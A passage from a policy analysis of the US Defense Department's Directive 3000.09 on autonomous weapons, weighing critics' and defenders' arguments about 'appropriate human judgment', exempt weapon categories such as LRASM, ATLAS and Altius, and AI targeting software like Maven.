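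In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, similarly objects that whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how widely one draws the loop, and that neither label sets a threshold for how much the person has to contribute. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. Horowitz also wants officials to drop this language. But "judgment" is open to the same objection, since a commander who approves a mission exercises judgment over the mission and not over each attack. DiNapoli would make meaningful human control the Pentagon's standard for choosing and engaging targets, and he argues that the department already applies something like it in a disjointed form.

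*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when machines work faster than people can think. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not cover defenses against very fast attacks.

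Horowitz's examples are a good argument against requiring five seconds for a human decision. A missile that looks for its target after losing its radio link cannot give anyone that time, so it would have to be an exception, and a commander would have to judge when the exception was justified. Five seconds might not help much anyway, since the Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute.

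The directive's lack of a threshold is harder to dismiss. Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the law of war and separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, not the directive, keep people involved on the battlefield, because commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and keep civilian harm proportionate. Schneider asked what such rules were worth under a secretary of war who tells commanders to kill everybody on a boat. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

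The reply is consistent, but it concedes a good deal. It attributes to the law of war effects that many people attribute to the directive's central phrase. It also depends on the Pentagon following its own rules, which is where his critics trust the department least.

### The wording constrained very little

People have had doubts about the phrase since the directive was issued. In November 2012, a contributor to the academic blog Duck of Minerva wrote in *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that it "leaves a lot open to interpretation", because people still disagree about whether humans are worse than machines at deciding when to fire. Anyone who thinks humans are worse could conclude that the appropriate level of human judgment is very low.

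Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic set out the fullest version of the criticism, which concerns who controls the standard, in their review of the 2023 text. The Pentagon wrote the phrase without making clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Its own officials apply the standard, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review. Outsiders do not learn the results. At a briefing on January 30, 2023, campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through the review, and a Pentagon official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. On this view, the Pentagon is bound by the standard only as far as it chooses to be.

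The review also found that several passages had become looser since 2012. The 2012 text called for testing and other measures to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected. The 2023 text asks for "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears in it six times and never in the 2012 version. Scharre also calls this a softer requirement. But Gubrud had attacked the old wording because neither mathematical analysis nor field tests can find every software bug or foresee everything an enemy will do. "Sufficient confidence" more accurately describes what tests can deliver, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

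A change to the definition of an unintended engagement is more serious. The 2012 definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operators did not mean to target, but the 2023 one covers only force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries about a weapon that hits the right target but also damages civilian infrastructure, and so harms civilians. Under the new definition this might not count as a failure. The official at the briefing said that the department had meant to broaden the term, but the new wording looks narrower, at least on collateral damage. The law of war still limits such harm, and officials in a senior review must consider the risks to people and objects that are not targets, but most weapons never reach that review.

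Two other complaints are weaker. The 2023 text replaces "shall" with "will". The official attributed this to the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall". The text also drops a reference to "loss of control", which the review connects to American dislike of the word "control" in international talks. But the deleted phrase referred to unauthorized people taking over a weapon, not to human control of targeting. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires the operator to keep control over the choice of targets.

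Gubrud goes further, arguing that the directive removed a constraint. The American military had been reluctant to hand attack decisions to software, as the 2003 meeting and the canceled missiles show, and he cites a 2013 poll in which people close to the military were especially likely to strongly oppose autonomous weapons. In his view, the directive overrode that resistance by letting three officials approve weapons that the lawyers had thought they could never sign off on. Gubrud considers the approval criteria not much more stringent than those for any other weapon. Horowitz describes them in almost the same way, as a simple checklist based on existing rules, but considers this a merit.

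The critics also worry about the exempt categories. The directive does not specify what an operator must do to select a target, and Gubrud asked whether a spoken OK or a gesture would be enough. A system that finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for that OK would need only a trivial modification, perhaps a hack, to attack without it.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, found similar leeway in the newer exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, he imagines a robot dog carrying supplies in enemy territory. Because it might be attacked, it could carry an autonomous cannon without any senior official's approval. If it wandered near a formation of tanks, it could fight them. The exemption allows only equipment to be targeted, but tanks usually have people inside.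 In the same article, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association calls the 2023 revision a "green light" for program managers, who now know which criteria they have to meet. Mary Wareham calls the directive "not a policy of self-restraint".

#### A barrier that officials believed in

Wareham's description is accurate, but it is a weak criticism of the drafters, who set out to reduce accidents, not to renounce a kind of weapon. A bigger problem for the critics is that some people inside the Pentagon behaved as if the directive restrained them. Kahn reports that some leaders saw the review as, in practice, a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. If officials held back because of the policy, it constrained them regardless of what its text allows.

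Critics can reply that a constraint based on a misunderstanding lasts only until someone clears it up, which Horowitz has been trying to do. Such a constraint also gives outsiders nothing to check. Human Rights Watch therefore asks for transparent reviews, limits on waivers, and national law that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the phrase into law by requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft does not detail what that judgment would look like. Such a law would stop the Pentagon from dropping the phrase but would still let it decide what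 the phrase means. The White House's June 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with external regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

### The policy held useful weapons back

In that memorandum the White House blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and told national security agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It argued that competitors had meanwhile continued to develop and use autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum singles out the directive for an update but names no weapon that the directive delayed, so it offers little evidence for its criticism. It still requires rigorous testing and accountable commanders.

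Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande come closer to making the case in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which followed the memorandum. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most of them depend on a continuous link to an operator, so jamming, terrain or distance can make a drone useless. A strike by one small drone also typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to decide on the attack. An army that wants to use drones in very large numbers will run out of crews unless software takes over some of this work.

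Armies learn to use such software by using it, and Bondar and Mande argue that Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", they write. Every year of delay harms the United States, even if nobody records the harm, because Russia gains experience that Washington cannot quickly buy.

Even people who want tighter rules accept much of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, since autonomy can determine whether a machine that loses contact continues its mission or stops working. The claim about Russia is less secure, because Bondar and Mande write in one passage that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and in another that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, although Russia has come closest with its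 V2U.

None of this shows that the directive caused the delay, which would require a mechanism. Kahn suggests one when she writes that the policy's lack of clarity cast a shadow over the development of autonomous technologies. Kaplow's point that standards take more work to use than rules gives a reason to expect this effect. A program manager who cannot tell how much human judgment is enough, and who would have to answer for an accident, may well settle for less autonomy than the policy allows.

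#### Delay with other causes

Horowitz rejects the charge that the requirements themselves are a burden. He says they require a military service to prove that a weapon works and is legal, which it would have to do for any weapon. As a remedy, Bondar and Mande propose that the military start experimenting with autonomy now in its own training and exercises. Those experiments would not need the senior officials' approval.

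The timing also weakens the case for blaming the directive. Gubrud quotes a 2012 report, written before the Pentagon had the policy, in which the Defense Science Board complained of "material obstacles within the Department" to the broad acceptance of autonomy. Bondar and Mande spend far more space on other causes, such as grand plans that take years to reach soldiers, separate networks in each service, and the effort of connecting old equipment. They would even extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover the software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which on its own would bring more systems within reach of the senior review.

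Americans for Responsible Innovation has a more basic objection, that autonomy's mistakes are hardest to stop in the conditions where it is most useful. For example, nobody can call back a drone that carries on after losing its link. The group adds that a system trained on one kind of terrain can be wrong with high confidence on another, such as a model trained on overhead images of Houston and then used on images of Russia or Germany. It also argues that caution is easiest early on, because once a weapon is in service, units depend on it and its supporters will resist new limits.

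Those who think the policy held weapons back can reply partly with Horowitz's point that myths about the directive created imaginary barriers and then real ones. If officials misread a policy for ten years, the people who wrote it bear some of the responsibility, especially when, as Scharre says, the 2012 text did not explain how to begin the review. On this account, the directive could have slowed weapons that it never forbade. That is a reason to write a clearer policy, but it does not show that a looser one would have been better.

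### The facts in dispute

The three views depend on different assumptions about what happened inside weapons programs. Some of those assumptions conflict, and evidence about them could favor one view over another.

| Question | If the wording made autonomy possible | If the wording constrained very little | If the policy held weapons back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did designers build to fit the categories? | Yes, where a human choice of target made the weapon better or safer | Yes, on paper, with the capacity for autonomy left in place | Yes, and they gave up useful autonomy to do it |
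| Did the review stop or slow anything? | It improved weapons that later won approval | No, because programs avoided it or officials waived it | Yes, or the prospect of it discouraged proposals |
| Would the same weapons have appeared anyway? | Fewer of them, or with less trust from their users | Yes, at about the same time | Yes, and sooner |
| Does the standard hold when leaders want speed? | Yes, because testing and the law still apply | No, because the same leaders can reinterpret or waive it | Yes, unless leaders remove the barriers |

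To judge whether the directive's wording influenced weapon design, it would help to know what a program office wanted before it learned which category would need the review, and whether users could switch the weapon to autonomous operation without engineering work. The existence of weapons that fit the exempt categories would not settle the question, because both supporters and critics of the directive would expect to find weapons like those Just Security describes, which only doctrine and policy keep semi-autonomous.

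The number of senior reviews is also hard to interpret. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had needed one. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had the features that trigger a review or the department had waived it. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged people from proposing such weapons. The count would be zero in all three cases, so evidence about proposals that officials dropped, redesigned or never sent up would be more useful.

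Comparisons with other times and countries partly answer whether the same weapons would have appeared without the directive. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, so defensive guns did not need the directive. Weapons that search for targets to attack are a better test. The two Lockheed Martin missile programs ended before the directive existed, which suggests that it was not the only obstacle. Bondar and Mande write that even Russia, which they describe as free of Western ethical and regulatory limits, has not fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. If they are right, technology has probably held everyone back to some extent. Neither comparison rules out a smaller effect from the directive, such as a year's delay or a more cautious design.

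The question about speed is the most current of the four. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, two officials setting up the new command gave it until October 1, 2027, to reach initial operating capability. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they expect the defense secretary to delegate whatever authorities he already has. The mission statement quoted in the article covers rapid production, scale and cost but does not mention human judgment. A one-page memo about a new headquarters would not normally restate weapons policy, so the omission is weak evidence. It would be more telling if a senior official turned down an autonomous weapon, or sent it back for more testing, while the secretary was pressing to have it.

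## Whether weapons were designed to fit the exempt categories

Weapons that the Pentagon classifies as semi-autonomous skip the senior review, so a program office that wants to avoid two rounds of high-level approval has a reason to leave the choice of targets to a person. The directive's classification rules may therefore have shaped American weapons more than its call for "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which is much harder for an engineer to act on than a rule about who selects the target.

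The best evidence that weapons were designed to fit an exempt category would be a design that changed because of it. A weapon that merely fits the category is weak evidence, because the drafters defined it around weapons that already existed. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace those weapons back to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. The Wren ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submariners fired it at a ship they had already found, because firing it into open ocean would have wasted a torpedo. Most guided weapons since then have worked the same way, for much the same reason.

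The United States tried weapons that searched for their own targets. In the 1980s the Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that flew a search pattern, and retired it in the 1990s. Two experimental weapons, Tacit Rainbow, which targeted radars, and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which targeted tanks, never entered service. The American military had mostly moved away from weapons that searched for their own targets before anyone wrote a category that favored those without this ability.

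### The LRASM anti-ship missile

Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) set off the first public argument about the categories. StrategyPage's *A True Autonomous Hunter-Killer Missile* (2013) describes its first field test, in which a B-1B bomber launched the missile towards an area where three uncrewed, destroyer-sized ships were moving about. The missile followed satellite-navigation waypoints for several hundred kilometers, then flew a search pattern, looking for electronic or visual signs of one of the ships, and found one. In a Lockheed Martin video that Gubrud (2015) describes, the missile also steers around unexpected threats, picks out one ship from others nearby and plans an approach that will get past the ship's defenses, all without contact with a person.

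The people involved choose the target before launch and have no role afterward. A November 2014 post on Duck of Minerva described two colleagues disagreeing about whether the missile is autonomous. One said it is, because it selects and engages a target, and the other said it is not, because a human picks the targets in advance. The post concluded that both were right, since the answer depends on whether the decision that matters is choosing the patch of sea a convoy occupies or choosing a ship within the convoy.

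At a robotics competition near Miami in December 2013, Gubrud had already asked officials of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon, a classification that would have made it a candidate for senior review. They did not answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later got the Pentagon to confirm that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

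Gubrud disputes that label because of what happens in the last minutes of the flight. The missile's computer compares radar and infrared signals with a database and scores how well the ship ahead matches its target. Engineers can set the passing score high, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything. Although a person has chosen a particular ship, the computer determines whether the ship ahead is the right one.

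Scharre and Horowitz replied that classification should depend on the human decision, so a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". Gubrud answered that the Terminator would pass this test as long as a person had named its target.

Gubrud is right about the machine's decision, but a homing torpedo makes a cruder version of the same decision. He accepts this, and would call many existing missiles autonomous and then exempt them from any ban. Scharre and Horowitz draw a more useful distinction, based on how freely a weapon can search. An ordinary missile that locks on after launch searches a small area for a short time. LRASM fits this description less well, because a cruise missile can take up to several hours to arrive, and a warship at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometers in one hour. On a longer flight, the missile must search a larger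 area and rely more on its recognition software. The Duck of Minerva post raised the question of how large a search area could become before human control over it stopped being meaningful.

There is little sign that the directive changed LRASM's design. The missile was tested within ten months of Ashton Carter's signature, so engineers must have settled its main features earlier. The missile may even have influenced the policy. The Department of Defense's 2012 text allowed semi-autonomous weapons to attack "specific target groups" without defining the term. The definition added in 2023 gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example, which fits a missile sent after a group of ships very well. The policy determined how LRASM was classified and spared the program a review, but the match between the policy and the missile's design doesn't show that either shaped the other.

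### ATLAS, the Army's targeting aid

In February 2019 the news site Quartz found an Army notice asking companies and academics for help with the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. The Army wanted ground vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand. Quartz's headline was about tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines".

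The engineers described a more modest system in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). The software would analyze the vehicle's sensor feeds and list "objects of interest", and the crew could add to the list, delete from it or turn the system off. When a crew member picked an object, ATLAS would point the gun at it, and the gunner would look through the sights and decide whether to fire. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said that a soldier had to press a palm switch to fire, and that otherwise the firing pin would never reach the weapon.

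A prototype worked much like this in 2020. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that touching a target on the screen swung the gun onto it, while the software recommended which ammunition to use and whether to fire a single shot or a burst. The gunner could accept the recommendation and pull the trigger, change the settings or break off, all within seconds. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tried it on a range in Maryland. He tapped a picture of a target, and a turret 20 yards away aimed its 50mm cannon at it, though the Army had disabled the firing button for visitors. According to an Army video by Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, crews could engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. By then the Army had replaced "Automated" with "Aided" in the system's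 name, as the video's title shows.

#### The reworded notice

An Army official told Defense One's *US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" changes to the ATLAS notice after the Quartz story. The Army then added a paragraph, reproduced in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, stating that all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions were subject to Directive 3000.09, "which was updated in 2017", and that policy had not changed. The 2017 update had only corrected titles and references. According to Gizmodo's *Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder Policy*, the Army left the original wording as it was, so it was still asking industry for the same machine.

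The reassurance was also weaker than many readers thought. A Pentagon spokesperson advised Breaking Defense not to write that the department had a "human in the loop" requirement, because the directive does not use the phrase. Freedberg (2019), in *Fear & Loathing In AI*, blamed the affair on both clumsy Army language and real loopholes in the policy.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the most prominent critic of ATLAS. He called it "lethal autonomy in all but name" because the Army could easily remove the approval step. Breaking Defense agreed that this was physically possible, since an engineer could rig a motor to press the switch. Horowitz told Defense One that the directive's own definitions left it unclear whether ATLAS would count as fully autonomous. By the engineers' description, it would not count, because a soldier picks every target.

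#### A stricter design than the category required

Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisition chief, soon proposed going further. In Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019), he described a turret that would identify five targets and propose an order for attacking them. Once a person confirmed, the gun would fire at only those five. This would need an automated trigger, which ATLAS lacked. Russell saw this as the start of a slide towards autonomous tanks. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, praised the plan as a way to gather data on whether soldiers could trust such a weapon.

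Jette's turret appears to be semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions, although Breaking Defense put it in the supervised autonomous category. If an operator has approved each of the five targets, the gun attacks only targets that an operator selected, and the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank those targets and time its own shots. Jette's version would therefore be exempt too, at least if the operator really looks at all five.

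The Army could have automated the trigger and stayed in the exempt category, so the exemption cannot explain the palm switch. Older habits explain it better. Don Reago, who ran the Army's night vision laboratory, had worked on target recognition for 30 years. He said that the Army had always called the field "assisted" target recognition because the usual term, "automated", played down the human role, and that no senior Army leader had ever told him they wanted to take the human out. The Army had also had a bad experience with SWORDS, a small robot with a machine gun that it sent to Iraq in 2007. The program ended after the robot began moving its gun unpredictably.

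The directive could still have mattered indirectly. Army Undersecretary Ryan McCarthy told Breaking Defense that "our policy is having a human in the loop" because people understand context. He may have believed that the directive required it. Jette, who worked under the same directive, had different priorities. "Time is the weapon," he said, and he wanted to make the turret as fast as possible before his engineers added safety features and human controls. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thought his plan went well beyond a car's blind-spot warning, the comparison Scharre had offered Quartz. The policy clearly changed how the Army described ATLAS, but there is only weak evidence that it changed the weapon's design.

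### Loitering munitions and uncrewed aircraft

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles while it or its operator looks for a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous on almost any reading of the term. According to Just Security, a person flew the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link failed, the drone could keep pursuing the target the operator had selected.

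That behavior matches the most specific design instruction in the 2012 directive. The Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost communications, attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Unlike the judgment standard, this rule specified what the software must not do when jamming begins. Of the sorting rules, it is the most likely to have shaped hardware or code between 2012 and 2023.

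A weapon's match with an exempt category does not prove that it was designed to fit. When a drone loses its link halfway through a dive, it has few good options, and the obvious choice for any engineer is to have it continue towards the target it is already tracking. An early requirements document in which the Army asked for more autonomy, and a later one that cited the directive, would settle the question.

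The 2023 text drops the instruction about lost communications. A drone that starts searching for targets on its own when jammed would still need the senior review, because it is intended to work autonomously in that mode. But designers now have to infer this from the definitions.

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones come closest to what the claim about sorting rules predicts. Using the company's Lattice software, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. Anduril has advertised them as having an "operator on the loop", but Just Security reports that the operator does more in practice. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, a person must decide whether to attack or abort.

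The exemptions for supervised autonomous weapons cover only defense, so an Altius attack drone that struck unless somebody stopped it would need two rounds of senior approval. It needs neither if it waits for a person to decide whether to attack. The drone could apparently attack without that decision, but requiring it puts the drone in the exempt category.

Such restraints can have other causes, though. Just Security attributes many of them to technical limits, such as software that behaves unexpectedly in new surroundings or that an enemy can hack. It also warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so advertised abilities may exceed real ones. A customer who doubted the recognition software would want a person to check each target regardless of the directive. The evidence about Altius is suggestive, and would be strong if Anduril or a military customer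 named the review as the reason.

According to Horowitz, the present design of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft leaves the decision to use force with a pilot. Earlier exercises in Florida followed the same pattern. Scholastic reports that the mission of the Valkyrie, an experimental drone, was to find and evaluate threats with AI and to attack after a human had approved. Major Ross Elder, who flew an F-15 beside it, called it "a very strange feeling" to fly next to something that made its own decisions.

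An aircraft that waits for this sign-off is semi-autonomous. The bomber-hunting version that Horowitz imagines would be autonomous and offensive, so it would need senior review even if only the software had changed. The present design fits the semi-autonomous category, but the Air Force's limited experience with combat drones that make decisions could also explain the design, so the fit doesn't show that the category shaped it.

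### How "intended to" divides identical hardware

These weapons are semi-autonomous because of what the military intends them to do, and different things hold them to that intention.

| Weapon | What keeps it semi-autonomous | What would make it autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| LRASM | Planners choose a ship or a particular group before launch | An order to attack any ship of a given type in an area |
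| ATLAS | A soldier picks the target and presses a switch | An automated trigger, and permission to fire at targets that no soldier picked |
| Switchblade 600 | An operator selects the target before the final dive | Software that looks for a new target after the link fails |
| Altius | An operator decides on each attack | A setting that lets it attack unless the operator stops it |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | A pilot decides on the use of force | Permission to choose targets within a mission area |

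Only ATLAS would need a mechanical change to become autonomous. Most of the others would need new software or new settings, but LRASM, like other homing missiles, might need only a different order. The Center for Public Integrity described the Army's Joint Air-to-Ground Missile as able to pick out vehicles to attack "without human say-so". It is semi-autonomous when a helicopter crew fires it at vehicles they have already chosen, and autonomous when they fire it to find its own targets.

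Outsiders can seldom tell whether a human operator or the weapon itself carried out a strike. A 2021 United Nations report, cited by Just Security, covered the potential use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its strikes. Examining the drone would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how its users set it up that day.

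This weakens the claim that the sorting rules shaped designs. If a program office can qualify for the exemption based on intended use, it can build a weapon with the full set of functions, write procedures that use only some of them and record the weapon as semi-autonomous. The Duck of Minerva post warned that a fixed scale of control would tempt states to build weapons right up to a limit. The directive lets builders include functions beyond the limit, as long as commanders don't use them.

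The rules still constrain use. Commanders may not take a weapon outside its exemption without approval, and a trained operator who has never seen the autonomous setting is unlikely to switch it on in a hurry. But this protection depends on orders, training and honest records, which are easier to change than hardware. Gubrud suggests that an accountable operator should have to act deliberately whenever the system treats sensor data as a match for a selected target, and that the weapon should keep an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it. Inspectors could then compare what a military said it intended with what its weapons did.

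### The tank formation that scatters

A case from Just Security shows what the test of intent requires of a designer. At launch the swarm is clearly semi-autonomous, since an operator has chosen one tank formation, but the sighting is already 20 minutes old and the tanks disperse before the swarm arrives.

A tank that averages 30 kilometers an hour can be ten kilometers away after 20 minutes. If the tanks may have gone in any direction, they are somewhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers. The circle may also contain tanks of the same model from other units, some of which could be wrecks or could have been captured by friendly troops.

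Whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous depends on what the operator chose. If the operator chose those twelve vehicles, the drones have to recognize them individually. Scharre and Horowitz thought in 2015 that a weapon might one day identify a particular tank by its unique signature, but that weapons generally hit the right target because their users limited where and when they could search. If the operator chose whatever tanks were at that spot, the drones have nothing to attack once the tanks leave. The remaining possibility is that the swarm attacks any tank of the right model inside the circle, and a model is not a specific target group. The weapon would then have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous without the operator doing anything.

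Engineers could prevent this in several ways. The drones could have a time limit and a small search radius, and fly home or destroy themselves if the tanks have gone. Reconnaissance aircraft could follow the tanks and send the swarm updated positions, so that the drones attack only the vehicles the operator chose. Or each drone could send back a picture and wait for a new decision. Of these, only the time limit does not depend on a signal that could be jammed.

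Letting the swarm keep searching would make the most effective weapon, but a designer who wants to be sure of the exemption would choose one of the other three options. The sorting rule could therefore change what a company builds, and the resulting weapon would miss some tanks. A confident program office could still exploit the loose definition and let the swarm search a fairly large area. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if such a swarm broke the law of war. It asks the Pentagon to specify how closely connected the group must be.

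LRASM raises the same question at sea, where ships also move while the missile is in the air. The Pentagon's label for the missile suggests officials accept a good deal of searching when the target is a known group of warships. Searching for tanks near towns and roads is riskier because far more things on land can look like a target.

### Targeting software outside the directive

Maven Smart System is software that the military uses for intelligence and targeting, and it has no gun or warhead. Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, made it a formal program of record in March 2026. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for CSIS, call it effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Marine Corps has a license for it, and the Army has its own contract.

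The directive almost certainly does not cover it, because of the exclusion for systems that are not weapons. The department made that exclusion explicit only in 2023, and readers previously had to infer it. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

The exclusion looks odd when headquarters software is compared with ATLAS, since both help people find and choose targets. Because ATLAS aims a cannon, its screen must be readily understandable, its testers must try it in realistic conditions, and the Army must certify that its gunners know how to exercise appropriate judgment. The directive requires none of this for a headquarters tool, which can influence far more strikes than one tank crew could make. Other department policies, such as the ethical principles for AI, still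 apply to the software, and the law of war applies to every strike that follows.

The gunner is in some ways better placed than the staff officer, because he can see his target through his sights, while the officer approves a proposed target based on whatever data the software has assembled. When Schneider interviewed Horowitz in March 2026, he summed up the real danger as less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much.

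#### What is established about the war in Iran

The United States was striking Iran by February 28, 2026, and AI was automating or advising on steps before and after weapons fired, as Just Security describes. At a hearing in Washington in September, witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions, because AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

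Oliverio's article links the concern to a deadly strike on an Iranian school, which Military Times had described in March as casting a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. This link does not establish that Maven, or any other software, proposed the school as a target. To show that, investigators would need to know who or what first nominated the site, how old the intelligence was, and what the officer who approved the strike saw and had time to check. Someone working from an outdated list could make the same mistake without AI, but a program could also give a bad entry to a hurried officer who would have caught it with another ten minutes.

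A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also attributed to Directive 3000.09 the principle that a human operator "has always been in the loop", a phrase that a Pentagon spokesperson had asked reporters to avoid in 2019. Even if the directive did require a human in the loop for weapons, that requirement would not cover the software that directs the operator's attention.

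#### Redefining the weapon to include its software

Bondar and Mande propose a wider definition to close the gap. It would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as software that commands one. They argue that the directive's test already concerns the human role in targeting, not what the system is made of. A definition that covers only the drone leaves out the software layer where they expect the lethal decision will soon be made.

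Their logic is sound, but the new definition would affect Maven less than it first appears. Software that proposes a target and waits for an officer to act does not engage targets without further human intervention, so it would be semi-autonomous at most and still exempt from the senior review. It would become subject to the requirements that apply to every weapon, including realistic testing, clear controls and trained operators. Software that could also send orders directly to a drone, but whose settings prevent it, would raise the same problem of intent as the Altius.

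The proposal may also cover too much. Bondar and Mande write that it would include any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", and even a program that sorts intercepted messages can do that indirectly, several steps later. Officials would need to set a limit, perhaps by including only software that names a specific target or assigns a weapon to it. Just Security favors a smaller update that explains where existing systems belong and how the categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

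Reading the current words more broadly might solve part of the problem without a new definition. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that a weapon system is best understood as the munition together with its launcher, sensors, communications links and targeting process. On that reading, a targeting program that feeds a particular weapon is already part of a weapon system. The existing semi-autonomous category allows weapons to point out targets to operators and rank the selected ones, which is much of what such a program does. The Pentagon would then have to test the headquarters screen as carefully as the tank gunner's. It would still have no rule on how long an officer should spend on each proposed target, which was the worry in the September hearing.

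## Whether the directive, or something else, held autonomy back

The White House's June 2026 memorandum blamed bureaucracy for the slow adoption of military AI and ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The directive could have slowed autonomous weapons if officials conducting the senior review rejected or delayed them, or if people in the services avoided proposing them because of what they thought the policy required. Hardly anything about rejections or delays is public. There is better evidence about what people believed, and some senior officers and officials thought the directive included a requirement that it doesn't.

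### The public record of the senior review

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Senior reviewers had therefore not approved or refused any weapon in the directive's first six years. The number of waivers is less certain, because a weapon with a waiver would not have needed the review.

The Congressional Research Service (2019) gave a simpler explanation the same month, saying that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons, so there was nothing to review. In a later version, which Human Rights Watch quoted in February 2023, it wrote only that the country was not "known to be developing" such weapons. By March 2026 it was reporting that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing these weapons or already had them.

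Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review, and he treated this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding it was. A service had to meet eleven requirements, each with considerable evidence, and obtain the signatures of the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries. But the lack of attempts doesn't by itself show that the review was strict. There would also have been none if no service wanted a weapon that needed the review, or if program managers didn't know how to ask for one.

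Many programs were also at too early a stage to reach the first review. In February 2023 Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still experiments, including the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships. The directive doesn't restrict experimentation. The review can't have delayed programs that had not reached it, although the prospect of a review might have influenced their plans.

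Officials said much less after the department reissued the directive in January 2023. At that month's briefing for campaigners, an official would not discuss individual weapons but said the department was constantly talking about which ones should go through review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* recounts how a reporter then pursued the question for months. Michael Horowitz, still at the Pentagon, described the new working group as a clearinghouse for people unsure whether their weapon needed review, but he would not discuss any particular system. In September a spokesperson declined, without giving a reason, to add anything about weapons that had completed or were undergoing review.

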